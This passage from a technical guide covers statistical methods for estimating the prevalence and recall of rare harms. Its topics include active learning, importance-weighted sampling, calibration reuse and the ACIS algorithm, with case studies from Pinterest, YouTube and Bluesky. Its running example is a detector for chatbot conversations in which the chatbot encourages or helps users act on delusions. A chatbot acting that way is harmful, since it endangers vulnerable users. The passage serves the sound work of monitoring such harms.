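If the first model gives low scores to one type of violation, neither the highest-score rule nor uncertainty sampling will select examples of it. The team then never labels any examples of that type, so the next model doesn't learn it either, and a test set built from the labels won't contain it.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this directly. Their target was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. They started with 50 positives, all of them about Muslims, and 50 negatives. Each rule then chose 1,000 more comments to label, and the researchers measured how well the resulting classifier found hate speech against the groups missing from the seeds. The table gives averages over 25 runs:

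| Selection rule | F1 | Recall, Muslims | Recall, groups missing from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty | 0.06 | 10% | 2% |
| Disagreement between altered copies of the model | 0.10 | 23% | 9% |
| Farthest from labeled items | 0.10 | 30% | 16% |
| Discriminative | 0.16 | 53% | 55% |
| Discriminative, balanced by predicted class | 0.14 | 29% | 12% |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on the groups missing from the seeds. This was partly because the classifier was poor overall, with low recall even for the group in the seeds. But uncertainty sampling also under-selected the missing groups, which made up 64% of the positives in the pool and only 39% of the positives it chose. Selecting by disagreement didn't help much, probably because altered copies of one model share most of its mistakes.

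The discriminative rule trains a second model to tell labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then picks the comments that look least like the labeled ones. It found 101 positives on average, 94 of which were hate speech against the missing groups. F1 would have been a poor measure of this success. The two discriminative rules in the table had similar F1 scores, neither significantly below the best in the study, but one found 55% of the hate speech against the missing groups and the other found 12%.

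Adopting the discriminative rule everywhere would be premature. Precision was below 20% for every rule on this task. On a second task, with news articles, nearly every rule found the missing topic easily, and the discriminative rule had a lower F1 than most. Zaher and colleagues tried it on images, and after 25 rounds it had reached only 10% of the clusters, no better than random selection. They started with one seed instead of 50 and collected 250 labels instead of 1,000, which may explain the difference. A team can't check which result applies to it, because it doesn't know which types its seeds lack.

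A selection rule that misses one kind of positive can substantially inflate measured recall. In the running example, suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 daily positives, the chatbot helps the user act on the delusion without ever stating it. The detector misses all 100 and catches 800 of the other 900. If the selection rule never picks any of those 100, the team will estimate recall at 89% instead of 80%, even if it measures everything else perfectly.

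Farquhar and colleagues give a formula for this error. If $I$ is the set of items that the rule can never select, $N$ is the size of the pool and $L_n$ is the loss on item $n$ (here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise), then even after correcting for uneven selection, the estimated error rate is too low on average by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in I} L_n$$

For 100 missed conversations in a million, this is 0.01 percentage points. That is half of all the detector's misses, though it looks negligible as an error rate.

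### Making the labels usable for measurement

The correction requires every unlabeled item to have some chance of selection in each round. A rule that always takes the top 100 gives every other conversation no chance, and weighting can't fix that afterward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two easy changes. The team can pick at random with a small probability and otherwise follow its usual rule, or it can always sample at random but give higher probabilities to the items the rule prefers. It can then give more weight to labeled items that were less likely to be chosen. The weights also have to account for the shrinking pool and for selection probabilities that change from round to round.

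A random share is worth including in every batch, but on its own it provides little information about a rare harm. If 10% of 2,000 labels are random, those 200 conversations have only about an 18% chance of including even one positive at 0.1% prevalence. Finding one would give an estimate of about 5,000 positives in a pool of a million, when the true number is 1,000. The random share is more useful for estimating false positives, and it becomes more informative as rounds accumulate.

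Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting during training improved simple linear models but slightly harmed most of the neural networks they tried. Neural networks tend to fit their training data too closely. Active learning's extra emphasis on hard items partly offset this, and weighting removes that emphasis. So a team can train on the unweighted labels and apply the weights only when it evaluates.

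The weights don't correct for testing a model on its own training data. A detector prompted with a policy can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to learn from the labels. The labels can still be used to test it if they train only the separate model that searches for positives, nobody uses them to revise the detector's prompt or threshold, and the selection probabilities are known. A detector that learns from the labels needs a separate test sample. The team should draw that sample from traffic before the first round, then remove it and any other conversations by the same users from the pool.

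The team also has to record each item's selection probability at the time of the draw, along with the selection rule, the model version and the score. The next retraining will change the scores, and the original probabilities may then be impossible to reconstruct.

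## How is the prevalence of a rare harm estimated?

The simplest method is to label a random sample and count the positives. In the running example, 1,000 of the day's million conversations are positives, so 5,000 randomly chosen conversations contain about five. If the team finds exactly five, it estimates the prevalence at 0.1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. If the prevalence doubled the next month, the team would expect to find ten in a sample of the same size, but an increase from five to ten could easily be due to chance.

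*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimated the prevalence of videos that break its rules, which are rare. An estimate with a relative error of at most 20% requires roughly 100 positives, so at 0.1% prevalence, about 100,000 randomly sampled videos must be labeled.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Researchers can use a detector's scores to choose more of the likely positives for labeling, as in active learning, and correct for the uneven sampling with importance weights. If a conversation had a 1 in 20 chance of entering the sample, a positive label on it counts as 20 positives.

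Let $y_i$ be 1 if item $i$ is a positive and 0 if not, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the item ends up in the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total number of positives is

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This estimate is unbiased. Each item in the traffic adds $y_i/\pi_i$ to the estimate with probability $\pi_i$ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds $\pi_i \times y_i/\pi_i = y_i$. Summing these averages over all items gives the true total.

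The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is for sampling with replacement, where the same item can come up more than once. The team makes $n$ draws, and item $i$ has probability $p_i$ on each:

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{y_k}{p_k}$$

Here $k$ counts the draws. The average value of one draw is $\sum_i p_i \times y_i/p_i$, which is again the true total. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* checks both formulas on three farms that produce a total of 42 units of wheat. Over every possible sample of two draws, both estimates average exactly 42. Hansen–Hurwitz varied less in that example, but *Comparison of the Horvitz-Thompson strategy with the Hansen-Hurwitz strategy* (Prabhu-Ajgaonkar, 1987) proves that Horvitz–Thompson does better under several designs that make an item's chance of inclusion proportional to its size. The choice between the two estimators matters little when the sample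 is a tiny share of the traffic.

Neither proof assumes that the score is accurate, because the score affects only the chances of selection, and the weights cancel out that effect. The proofs do require that every positive has a nonzero chance of selection, that the team knows these chances, and that the labels are correct. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, simulated whole pipelines in which moderators also make mistakes. In these simulations, targeted sampling could greatly reduce variance, but it could also introduce bias when error rates or decision thresholds didn't suit the true prevalence.

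### An example with two layers

Suppose the team sorts the day's conversations by score and splits them into two layers. The top layer contains the 50,000 highest-scored conversations and 900 of the 1,000 positives. The bottom layer contains the other 950,000 conversations and the remaining 100 positives. The team labels 2,500 conversations from each layer.

A conversation in the top layer has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and one in the bottom layer has a 1 in 380 chance. The team should find about 45 positives in the top layer, which represent an estimated 900. It expects only 0.26 positives in the bottom layer, so about three-quarters of the time it finds none and the estimate stays around 900. If it finds one, the estimate rises by 380 to about 1,280. The estimate is right on average only because occasional large overestimates balance frequent small underestimates.

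The table compares this design with some alternatives, all using 5,000 labels. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Design | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,000 | 450 |
| 2,500 labels in each layer | 1,000 | 235 |
| 2,000 in the top layer, 3,000 in the bottom | 1,000 | 230 |
| 2,500 in each, but the score is useless | 1,000 | 600 |
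| All 5,000 in the top layer | 900 | 90 |

If the score is useless, the top layer is a random 5% of traffic with 50 positives in it. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise than one from a simple random sample, because half the labels go to that 5%.

Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, much as related examples do. A common measure, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, uses the weights $a_i$ of all the labeled items:

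$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum a_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2}$$

With 2,500 weights of 20 and 2,500 of 380, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 2,760. That is correct for the useless score, but with the good score, the 5,000 labels give as much precision as about 18,000 random ones. The formula accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not for the precision gained by finding more positives, so a team shouldn't treat its result as the precision of the prevalence estimate.

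The formula is more informative when applied to the positives alone. Suppose the team finds 45 positives with a weight of 20 each and one from the bottom layer with a weight of 380. These 46 positives are equivalent to only about 10 equally weighted ones. The positive from the bottom layer supplies 30% of the estimate, so the team should have several experts check its label.

The design in the last row of the table has the smallest typical error but is the most dangerous. Its estimates cluster around 900 and would stay there even if the positives in the bottom layer rose from 100 to 1,000, because it never samples that layer. Weighting can't correct for this, so every conversation needs some chance of selection, including those the detector scores as harmless and those it failed to score.

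### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent description of such a system. The paper reports that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run the system every day for over a year across several policy areas. A language model labels the sample, and the sampling weights can't correct its labeling errors.

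The system measures the share of views that went to violating posts, rather than the share of posts that violate, so a violating post counts once for each view. Counting user reports would not be a good substitute, since prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, but a team still has to choose whether to count conversations, messages or users. OpenAI's estimates for users and for messages show how much that choice matters.

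Each post $j$ gets a sampling weight based on its views that day, $C_j$, and a risk score $s_j$ from Pinterest's existing safety models:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

The exponent $\nu$ sets how strongly views affect selection, and $\gamma$ does the same for the score. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the chance of selection above zero for posts with very low scores. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. Pinterest uses $\nu = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, so a post with a score of 0.9 is about 90 times as likely to be selected on any draw as an equally viewed post with a score of 0.01.

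To draw the sample in one pass through the logs, the system picks a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each post, computes $-\ln(U)/w_j$, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. It then estimates prevalence as a ratio:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum C_j Y_j / p_j}{\sum C_j / p_j}$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the post's share of the total weight, and both sums run over the sampled posts. The numerator estimates views of violating posts, and the denominator estimates all views. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel, and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to $s_j + \epsilon$. The ratio of the two estimates is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. The system stores each sampled post's views by segment, such as country or part of the app, so one daily sample can also provide an estimate for each segment.

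For a new policy, the team first decides how small a week-to-week change it needs to detect and roughly guesses the prevalence. In Dobi and colleagues' formula, the smallest relative change the team can reliably detect is about 0.76 times the daily margin of error divided by the prevalence. Detecting a 10% change therefore requires a daily margin of at most 13% of the prevalence. The formula gives a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. The team then converts the margin into a required effective sample size.

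Next it runs two pilots for a few days, one with $\gamma = 0$ and one with $\gamma = 1$, and records the number of positives, the effective sample size and the interval width for each. It raises $\gamma$ only until it finds enough positives, while keeping the effective sample size above the required level. If a few heavily viewed posts dominate, it can lower $\nu$ instead.

This procedure uses Kish's effective sample size, which guards against extreme weights but does not predict precision. In a simulation with 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, and 10,000 labels, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%. The interval became 46% narrower, even though the effective sample size was only 43% of the number of labels. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sample was positive, but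 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, because low-scored posts rarely entered the sample and, when they did, a few very large weights dominated the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated a score that had become less accurate. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe. This agrees with the proof that a poor score doesn't cause bias. However, the test was mild, because the simulation drew violating posts' original scores from a smooth distribution that put almost none below 0.1, and fewer than 2% fell below it even after severe deterioration. With a new harm, the score may well miss a whole type of violation, like the 100 positives in the bottom layer of the example.

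In production at Pinterest, sampling by views and score found 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect relative changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%. It keeps the prevalences confidential, so these results don't show how well the system would work for a harm found in 0.1% of conversations.

Pinterest's standard interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The system also resamples the day's draws to get intervals that are more reliable when the weights are very uneven, and it flags estimates that depend on a few positives with large weights. Resampling can't help if the sample contains no low-scored positives.

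### YouTube's earlier method

Liu gives that problem more attention. In a toy example of Liu's with 1,000 labels, the estimated standard error was about 40% too small, on average, whenever the sample from the low-risk group contained no positives. The same problem occurs in the two-layer example if the team finds 45 positives in the top layer and none in the bottom. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 133, but the design's real one is about 235, so the interval is much too narrow. By the rule of three, the bottom layer could still contain up to about 1,140 positives even though the team found none in 2,500 labels, and that is more than the estimate for the whole day.

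YouTube therefore used a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which adds imaginary observations to each layer. In simulations resembling YouTube's problem, ordinary intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000, while the stratified Wilson intervals were slightly wider than necessary. The Wilson intervals also require layers that contain some positives, so Liu recommends using only a few layers, and survey textbooks suggest at most five to ten.

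The two platforms also choose their weights differently. Liu shows that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of an item's risk, which is the share of items with the same score that are positive. In the two-layer example, the risk is 1.8% in the top layer and about 0.01% in the bottom, a ratio of about 170. A conversation in the top layer should be about 13 times as likely to be sampled, which means about 2,000 labels in the top layer and 3,000 in the bottom. The even split made it 19 times as likely and did almost as well. Pinterest uses the score itself, which doesn't contradict Liu's result because a raw score is usually not a probability. A team that doesn't know how its scores relate to risk has to find a good exponent for them by trial and error.

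Estimating the risk from past labels can accidentally give some items no chance of selection. If an earlier sample had no positives in the lowest score range, the estimated risk there is zero, and the square-root rule would never sample from that range again. YouTube's safeguard, as in active learning, is to mix in some ordinary random sampling:

$$q_{\text{mixed}} = \lambda\,p + (1-\lambda)\,q$$

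Here $p$ is the distribution that the team wants to measure, such as a uniform distribution over all conversations, $q$ favors likely positives, and $\lambda$ is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. No item can then count for more than $1/\lambda$ times what it would in a simple random sample. With 5,000 labels from a million conversations, each label in a simple random sample would represent 200 conversations, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ a label can represent at most 1,000.

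YouTube relied on human reviewers, who don't finish every item in time. If they review the highest-scored items first, the unfinished items are mostly low-scored, and ignoring them makes the estimate too high. Calculating the rate of positives in each layer, then weighting the layers by their true sizes, removes this bias as long as finished and unfinished items in a layer are equally likely to be positive. If positives take longer to review, the estimate is still biased.

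Overall, YouTube's method more than tripled the number of positives in the sample and made the intervals over 30% narrower.

### Reusing a calibration on new data

Labeling a new sample every day is expensive, so a team may want to label one sample and then rely on scores alone. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains what the team must assume to do this. In the calibration phase, the team labels a sample from one dataset and learns how scores relate to gold labels. In the extrapolation phase, it scores a new dataset without labeling it and assumes that part of this relationship still holds.

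One way to estimate prevalence is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, which means that a conversation with a given score is as likely to be a positive as before. Another is to assume that the score distributions are stable, which means that the mix of scores among positives has not changed, and neither has the mix among negatives. The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates for a rare harm.

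Suppose that a month after the two-layer sample, 60,000 of the day's million conversations score above the old cutoff instead of 50,000. If the calibration curve is stable, 1.8% of those 60,000 are positives, plus about 0.01% of the rest, which makes about 1,180. If the score distributions are stable, 90% of positives and 4.915% of negatives still score above the cutoff, so the number of positives $P$ has to satisfy

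$$0.9P + 0.04915\,(1{,}000{,}000 - P) = 60{,}000$$

The equation gives about 12,750 positives. This assumption fixes the share of negatives with high scores, so the equation attributes nearly all the additional high scores to a large rise in positives. If the number above the cutoff had fallen to 49,000, the estimated number of positives would be below zero.

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with strong and weak classifiers, at much higher prevalences:

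| What was really stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60% | 53% | 60% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60% | 24% | 61% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33% | 33% | 98% |

With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused an error of a few points, but with a weak one it made the estimate useless.

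Which assumption to use depends on what caused the change. If a chatbot update makes the chatbot encourage delusions more often, but in the same ways as before, the score distributions should be roughly stable. If more users start writing fiction and the new conversations resemble earlier ones with the same scores, the calibration curve may be stable. Wu and Resnick suggest that social media content often fits the stable-curve assumption better, because readers judge a post by its words. But different texts can have the same score, and the curve changes if the mix of those texts changes.

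They tried both assumptions on a year of comments about news stories, using about 1,150 labeled comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The scores came from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic language. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did, and by the end of the year it determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic. In May 2022 the tool changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. Estimates that assumed stable distributions fell sharply, while those that assumed a stable curve, recalculated for the new version, barely moved. A sudden, lasting drop in real toxicity just then is unlikely, so the stable curve was probably the better assumption here.

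*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest relies on a stable calibration curve to measure prevalence in product experiments. Pinterest divides scores into ranges and estimates the share of positives in each from labels it already collects daily. It then applies these shares to about 250 groups of users a day. In about 300 checks against direct labeling of samples, the 95% interval from the scores contained the direct estimate 92% of the time. But Pinterest continually updates the calibration with new labels, so this isn't evidence that an old calibration would stay accurate.

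The scores were less reliable in an experiment where Pinterest used them to filter out posts above a threshold. Direct labeling showed that prevalence fell by 19% for one category and 24% for another, but the score-based estimates were 27% and 36%. A chatbot company that blocks replies above a threshold could overestimate its success in the same way. Xu and colleagues also warn that the same score may correspond to a different prevalence for different subjects. For example, AI-generated images may be more common among art posts than among home decor posts with the same score.

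### Why a new harm makes this harder

An established harm may change slowly enough for last month's calibration to be useful. A new harm can change faster, as users find new ways to talk about it, the company updates the chatbot, and new types of violation appear. Suppose a new type raises the number of positives in the bottom layer from 100 to 1,000, while the overall distribution of scores hardly changes. The true total is now 1,900, but an estimate from the old calibration would still be about 1,000 under either assumption. A fresh sample with 2,500 labels in each layer would have a 93% chance of including at least one positive from the bottom layer, compared with 23% before the new type appeared. An estimate from the fresh sample would be noisy but right on average.

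The policy may change too. If the revision turns some old negatives into positives, the calibration no longer matches the definition, a problem Wu and Resnick leave open. If the team has stored its samples and the probability that each was selected, it can relabel the samples under the new policy and recalculate past prevalence. Otherwise it can't tell how much of a rise in prevalence comes from the policy change.

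Wu and Resnick suggest checking whether a calibration still holds by labeling a second sample from the newer data and seeing which properties stayed the same. For a rare harm, this check has little power among low-scored conversations, where it matters most. Finding no positives among 2,500 low-scored conversations in each month doesn't rule out a large increase between the two months. The team therefore needs to keep labeling some low-scored conversations every week and pool the results over several weeks, even though nearly all will be negatives.

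## How can recall be estimated when the missed cases are unseen?

A team can estimate precision with few labels, because it only has to sample the conversations that the detector flagged. In the running example, 200 labeled flags include about 32 positives. Recall also depends on the 200 positives that the detector missed. These are scattered among 995,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 200 would contain none of them 96% of the time.

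Recall also requires the number of positives caught, which is the number of flags multiplied by the precision. A rough estimate of precision is enough, because most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the number of misses. If the team knows only that precision is between 11% and 21%, the detector's 5,000 flags include between 550 and 1,050 positives. With 200 misses, recall would be between 73% and 84%.

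### What a random sample of unflagged items shows

Suppose the team has labeled all 5,000 flags, so it knows that the detector caught exactly 800 positives. It then labels 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations. On average these include one miss, and each miss found represents 199 in the day's traffic:

| Misses found | How often | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
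| 1 | 37% | 199 | 80% |
| 2 | 18% | 398 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 597 or more | 57% or less |

More than a third of the time, the team finds no misses and estimates recall at 100%. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 597 misses, so the team can conclude only that recall is above about 57%. If it finds one miss, the estimate happens to be right, but the 95% interval runs from 42% to 99%.

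Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general relation. If a team labels $N$ random items from all traffic, the prevalence is $\epsilon$ and the recall is $R$, then the variance of the estimated recall is approximately

$$\frac{R(1-R)}{N\epsilon}$$

A harm that is ten times rarer therefore requires ten times as many labels. In the running example, estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 246,000 labels. Labeling only unflagged conversations and using the known count of 800 reduces that to about 196,000.

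### Layers of unflagged items

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall. The two measures correspond to rights that the law has to balance, because wrongly removing a post restricts someone's freedom of expression and missing one may leave discriminatory content online. The law also has to respect companies' freedom to do business, so the cost of estimating recall matters legally.

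To reduce that cost, Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. A separate model scores the unflagged items, and the team sorts them by score into layers of equal size. People label a random sample from each layer, and the team adds up the estimated misses. As with prevalence, a poor score makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. The best number of labels for layer $h$ is

$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

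where $N_h$ is the number of items in the layer and $p_h$ is the share of them that are misses. Nobody knows $p_h$ in advance, so the team labels a small pilot sample in every layer, estimates $p_h$, and uses the estimates to distribute the remaining labels. Adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot sample ensures that no layer's estimate is zero. This is a simplified version of a method from Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, who used it to estimate precision with about 20% less labeling.

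Wei and colleagues tested the approach on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Annotators had labeled 5.9% of them toxic. The simulated moderation system removed any comment containing at least one of ten words. It was nearly 95% accurate, but its recall was only 33%. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic. The goal was to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, which would place recall between 29% and 38%. The best version of stratified sampling saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed, while the worst choices of layers and sample sizes saved almost nothing. When Wei and colleagues made positives rarer by defining toxicity more strictly, adding layers stopped helping because each layer had too few pilot labels.

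They also estimated how many personal attacks moderators missed in six Reddit communities in December 2022. They labeled 400 visible comments per community, 50 in each of eight layers, and calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers had incomplete records of removed comments and assumed that every removal was a correctly identified personal attack. That assumption especially inflates the estimate for r/legaladvice, where moderators remove many comments for being off topic.

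The published intervals also look too narrow. In r/legaladvice, an estimated 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, which corresponds to six of the 400 labeled comments. If those 400 were a simple random sample, the interval for recall would run from about 70% to 93%, but the paper reports 81% to 86%. Stratification that reduces the labels needed by a third can't explain a gap that large.

In the running example, stratification helps only a little. Suppose the 5,000 flagged conversations are all among the day's 50,000 highest-scored ones. The other 45,000 in that top layer contain 100 misses, and the 950,000 in the bottom layer contain the other 100. If the team splits 5,000 labels evenly between the two layers, the typical error is about 200 misses, the same as with random sampling. The best split, with about 900 labels in the top layer and 4,100 in the bottom, lowers the error to about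 170. It needs 30% fewer labels than random sampling for the same error, which is in line with the Reddit results. But an error of 170 is nearly as large as the true number of misses, 200. Estimating recall to within 5 points would still take about 139,000 labels.

### Giving each item its own chance of selection

Instead of using a few layers, a team can set a separate chance of selection for each item. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the chances that minimize the variance of an estimated F-score for a fixed number of labels. (F-scores are a family of measures that includes F1, with precision and recall at its two extremes.) Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, gives the version for recall. If $p(x)$ is the probability that item $x$ is a positive, its chance of selection should be proportional to

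$$\begin{cases}(1-R)\sqrt{p(x)} & \text{if the detector flagged it}\\[2pt] R\sqrt{p(x)} & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

The square root gives more weight to likely positives because only positives affect recall. The factors $R$ and $1-R$ reflect how much missed and caught positives, respectively, change the estimate. If we count a caught positive as 1 and a missed one as 0, recall is the average. With a recall of 80%, a miss is 0.8 away from the average and a catch is 0.2 away, so the team should sample an unflagged item four times as often as a flagged item that is equally likely to be a positive. The best design for estimating precision samples only flagged items.

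After labeling, the team weights each positive by the inverse of its chance of selection, as it would when estimating prevalence. Estimated recall is the total weight of the positives the detector caught divided by the total weight of all positives.

The formula requires $p(x)$ for every item, as well as the recall the team is trying to measure. Sawade substitutes the detector's own probabilities for $p(x)$ and calculates what recall would be if those probabilities were correct. In a test on 33,296 emails, fewer than 150 labels chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate of a spam filter's recall as 800 random labels.

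This approach does badly when the detector is confidently wrong. If the detector gives a missed positive a one-in-a-million probability, the team samples that item only a hundredth as often as an unflagged item with a probability of 1%. When Sawade estimated overall error rates for naïve Bayes classifiers, a simple type of model that tends to be overconfident, the method rarely selected their confident mistakes, and ordinary random sampling gave more accurate estimates. The method's advantage with the spam filter also shrank when the test emails were less like the ones the filter had learned from. A detector for a new harm may well have the same problems, since nobody has been able to check its probabilities for that harm. With enough labels, the weights would correct for sampling confident misses so rarely, but with a few hundred, the team will usually find none of them and overestimate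 recall.

Some detectors give only a yes or no. The formula then treats all unflagged items alike, so the team has to sample them at random unless it gets scores from another model.

Marchant and Rubinstein try to correct the probabilities during labeling. They divide the items into 256 groups by score and label them in batches. After each batch, they update the estimated share of positives in every group and recalculate each item's chance of selection. The groups form a tree, so labels in one group inform the estimates for groups with similar scores. Each label keeps the weight from the batch in which it was drawn, and the final estimate uses all the labels.

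This method was tested on seven datasets, mainly by estimating F1. After 2,000 labels, it had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on six of them. One dataset, for matching product listings from two online stores, had about 1,075 negatives for each positive, close to the ratio in the running example. On that dataset, random and stratified sampling had average squared errors at least ten times as large as those of methods that gave each item its own sampling probability. However, the dataset had only 53,753 items, including about 50 positives, so 2,000 labels covered nearly 4% of it, compared with 0.2% of a million conversations. Adapting the probabilities also made little difference when the original scores were accurate.

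### ACIS, step by step

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, combine Sawade's formula with repeated recalibration, specifically for rare categories and very few labels. They call the algorithm Active Calibration and Importance Sampling, or ACIS. It needs only the detector's scores and verdicts, and works as follows:

1. Fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities of being a positive. The curve may never go down as the score rises. There are no labels yet, so the first curve uses the detector's own verdicts in place of correct answers. The starting guess for F1 is 0.5.
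2. Put these probabilities and the current estimate of F1 into Sawade's formula to get each item's chance of selection.
3. Draw items and have people label them. The first batch has 10 items, and each later batch is twice as large as the one before.
4. Estimate F1 from the weighted labels, including those from earlier batches.
5. Refit the curve using all the labels so far. In the first few rounds, blend it with the original curve, because a curve based on 10 or 30 labels is unstable.
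6. Return to step 2 until the labeling budget runs out, then take a weighted average of the estimates from the last few rounds.

Poms and colleagues tested ACIS on detectors for image categories, most with a prevalence of about 0.1% or less. With as few as 100 labels, the estimated F1 had a variance of 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07. If the estimate was 0.60, the true value would usually be between about 0.46 and 0.74. Estimates from 50,000 randomly chosen images had a variance of 0.003, which is not much better, because so few of those images belonged to the category. ACIS also estimates its own variance quite accurately from a single run, so a team can stop labeling when the estimate is precise enough.

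Labels chosen to measure one detector can be reused to measure another. When Poms and colleagues did this, the average squared error was at most twice as large as with labels chosen for the detector being measured. But the detectors they tested were similar, and labels chosen for one detector might work less well for another that makes very different mistakes.

### Would ACIS find the misses that matter?

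To get these results, ACIS samples in round $i$ only from the $3(i+1)n_{\text{pos}}$ highest-scored items, where $n_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of items the detector flagged. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample misses, but in their tests the reduction in variance far outweighed the bias. That makes sense for image categories where most positives have high scores.

The detector in the running example flags 5,000 conversations, so ACIS would sample from the top 30,000 in the first round and expand that pool by 15,000 in each later round. Nine rounds would use 5,110 labels, and by the ninth the pool would include only the top 150,000. The other 850,000 conversations would have no chance of being selected.

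This can create the same blind spot as active learning. If 100 of the 200 misses are of a type that always scores below the top 150,000, ACIS can never sample them, and the team will again estimate recall at 89% instead of the true 80%. The variance estimate does not reflect this error, because it covers only the items that ACIS can sample. More labels would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

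Leaving out the 100 hidden misses would only raise F1 from 0.267 to 0.271, because the 4,200 false flags affect it much more than the misses do. Poms and colleagues measured F1 in their experiments, so their good results don't show that ACIS would estimate recall well for a detector with this many false flags.

A team can still use ACIS for the high-scored conversations if it also samples the rest at random. Suppose it labels 3,000 of the remaining 850,000 and finds no positives. By the rule of three, there could still be as many as about 850 misses there. If ACIS's estimate of 100 misses in the top 150,000 is correct, recall could be anywhere from 46% to 89%. This range is wide, but it includes the true value, and most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scored conversations.

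### Bluesky's moderation service

Outsiders can rarely measure the recall of a platform's moderation, because they can't see what the platform removed. Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used this public data to audit Bluesky's default moderation system, which combines automatic detectors with human moderators. The paper reported a precision of 0.837 and a recall of 0.222.

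The precision figure comes from 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful. Two researchers judged each post, with a third breaking ties, and they found 837 unsafe. The sample contained about 111 posts for each of nine labels, but Bluesky uses some labels far more than others. The researchers confirmed all 111 posts labeled as pornography but only 51% of those labeled as rude. Pornography accounts for about 70% of the harm labels in their data, and weighting each label by its use raises precision to about 95%. The researchers also judged replies without seeing the original posts, so some of the labels they rejected may have been correct.

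The recall figure comes from a separate random sample of 1,000 posts. The researchers judged 27 of them unsafe, and Bluesky had labeled 6 of those, so recall was 22%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 41%. Bluesky probably misses more than half of what the researchers would call unsafe, but the sample is too small to show whether it catches a tenth or two fifths. It caught 6 of the 10 unsafe posts in categories that it labels automatically, and none of the 17 in categories that it leaves to human moderators, who mostly look at reported posts.

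Bluesky's labels are public, so a count of labeled posts across the whole site, not just the sample, could make this estimate more precise. If the count showed that exactly 0.6% of posts had a harm label, and if nearly all of those labels were correct, the remaining uncertainty would come mostly from the 21 misses in the sample. The interval would then shrink to about 16% to 32%.

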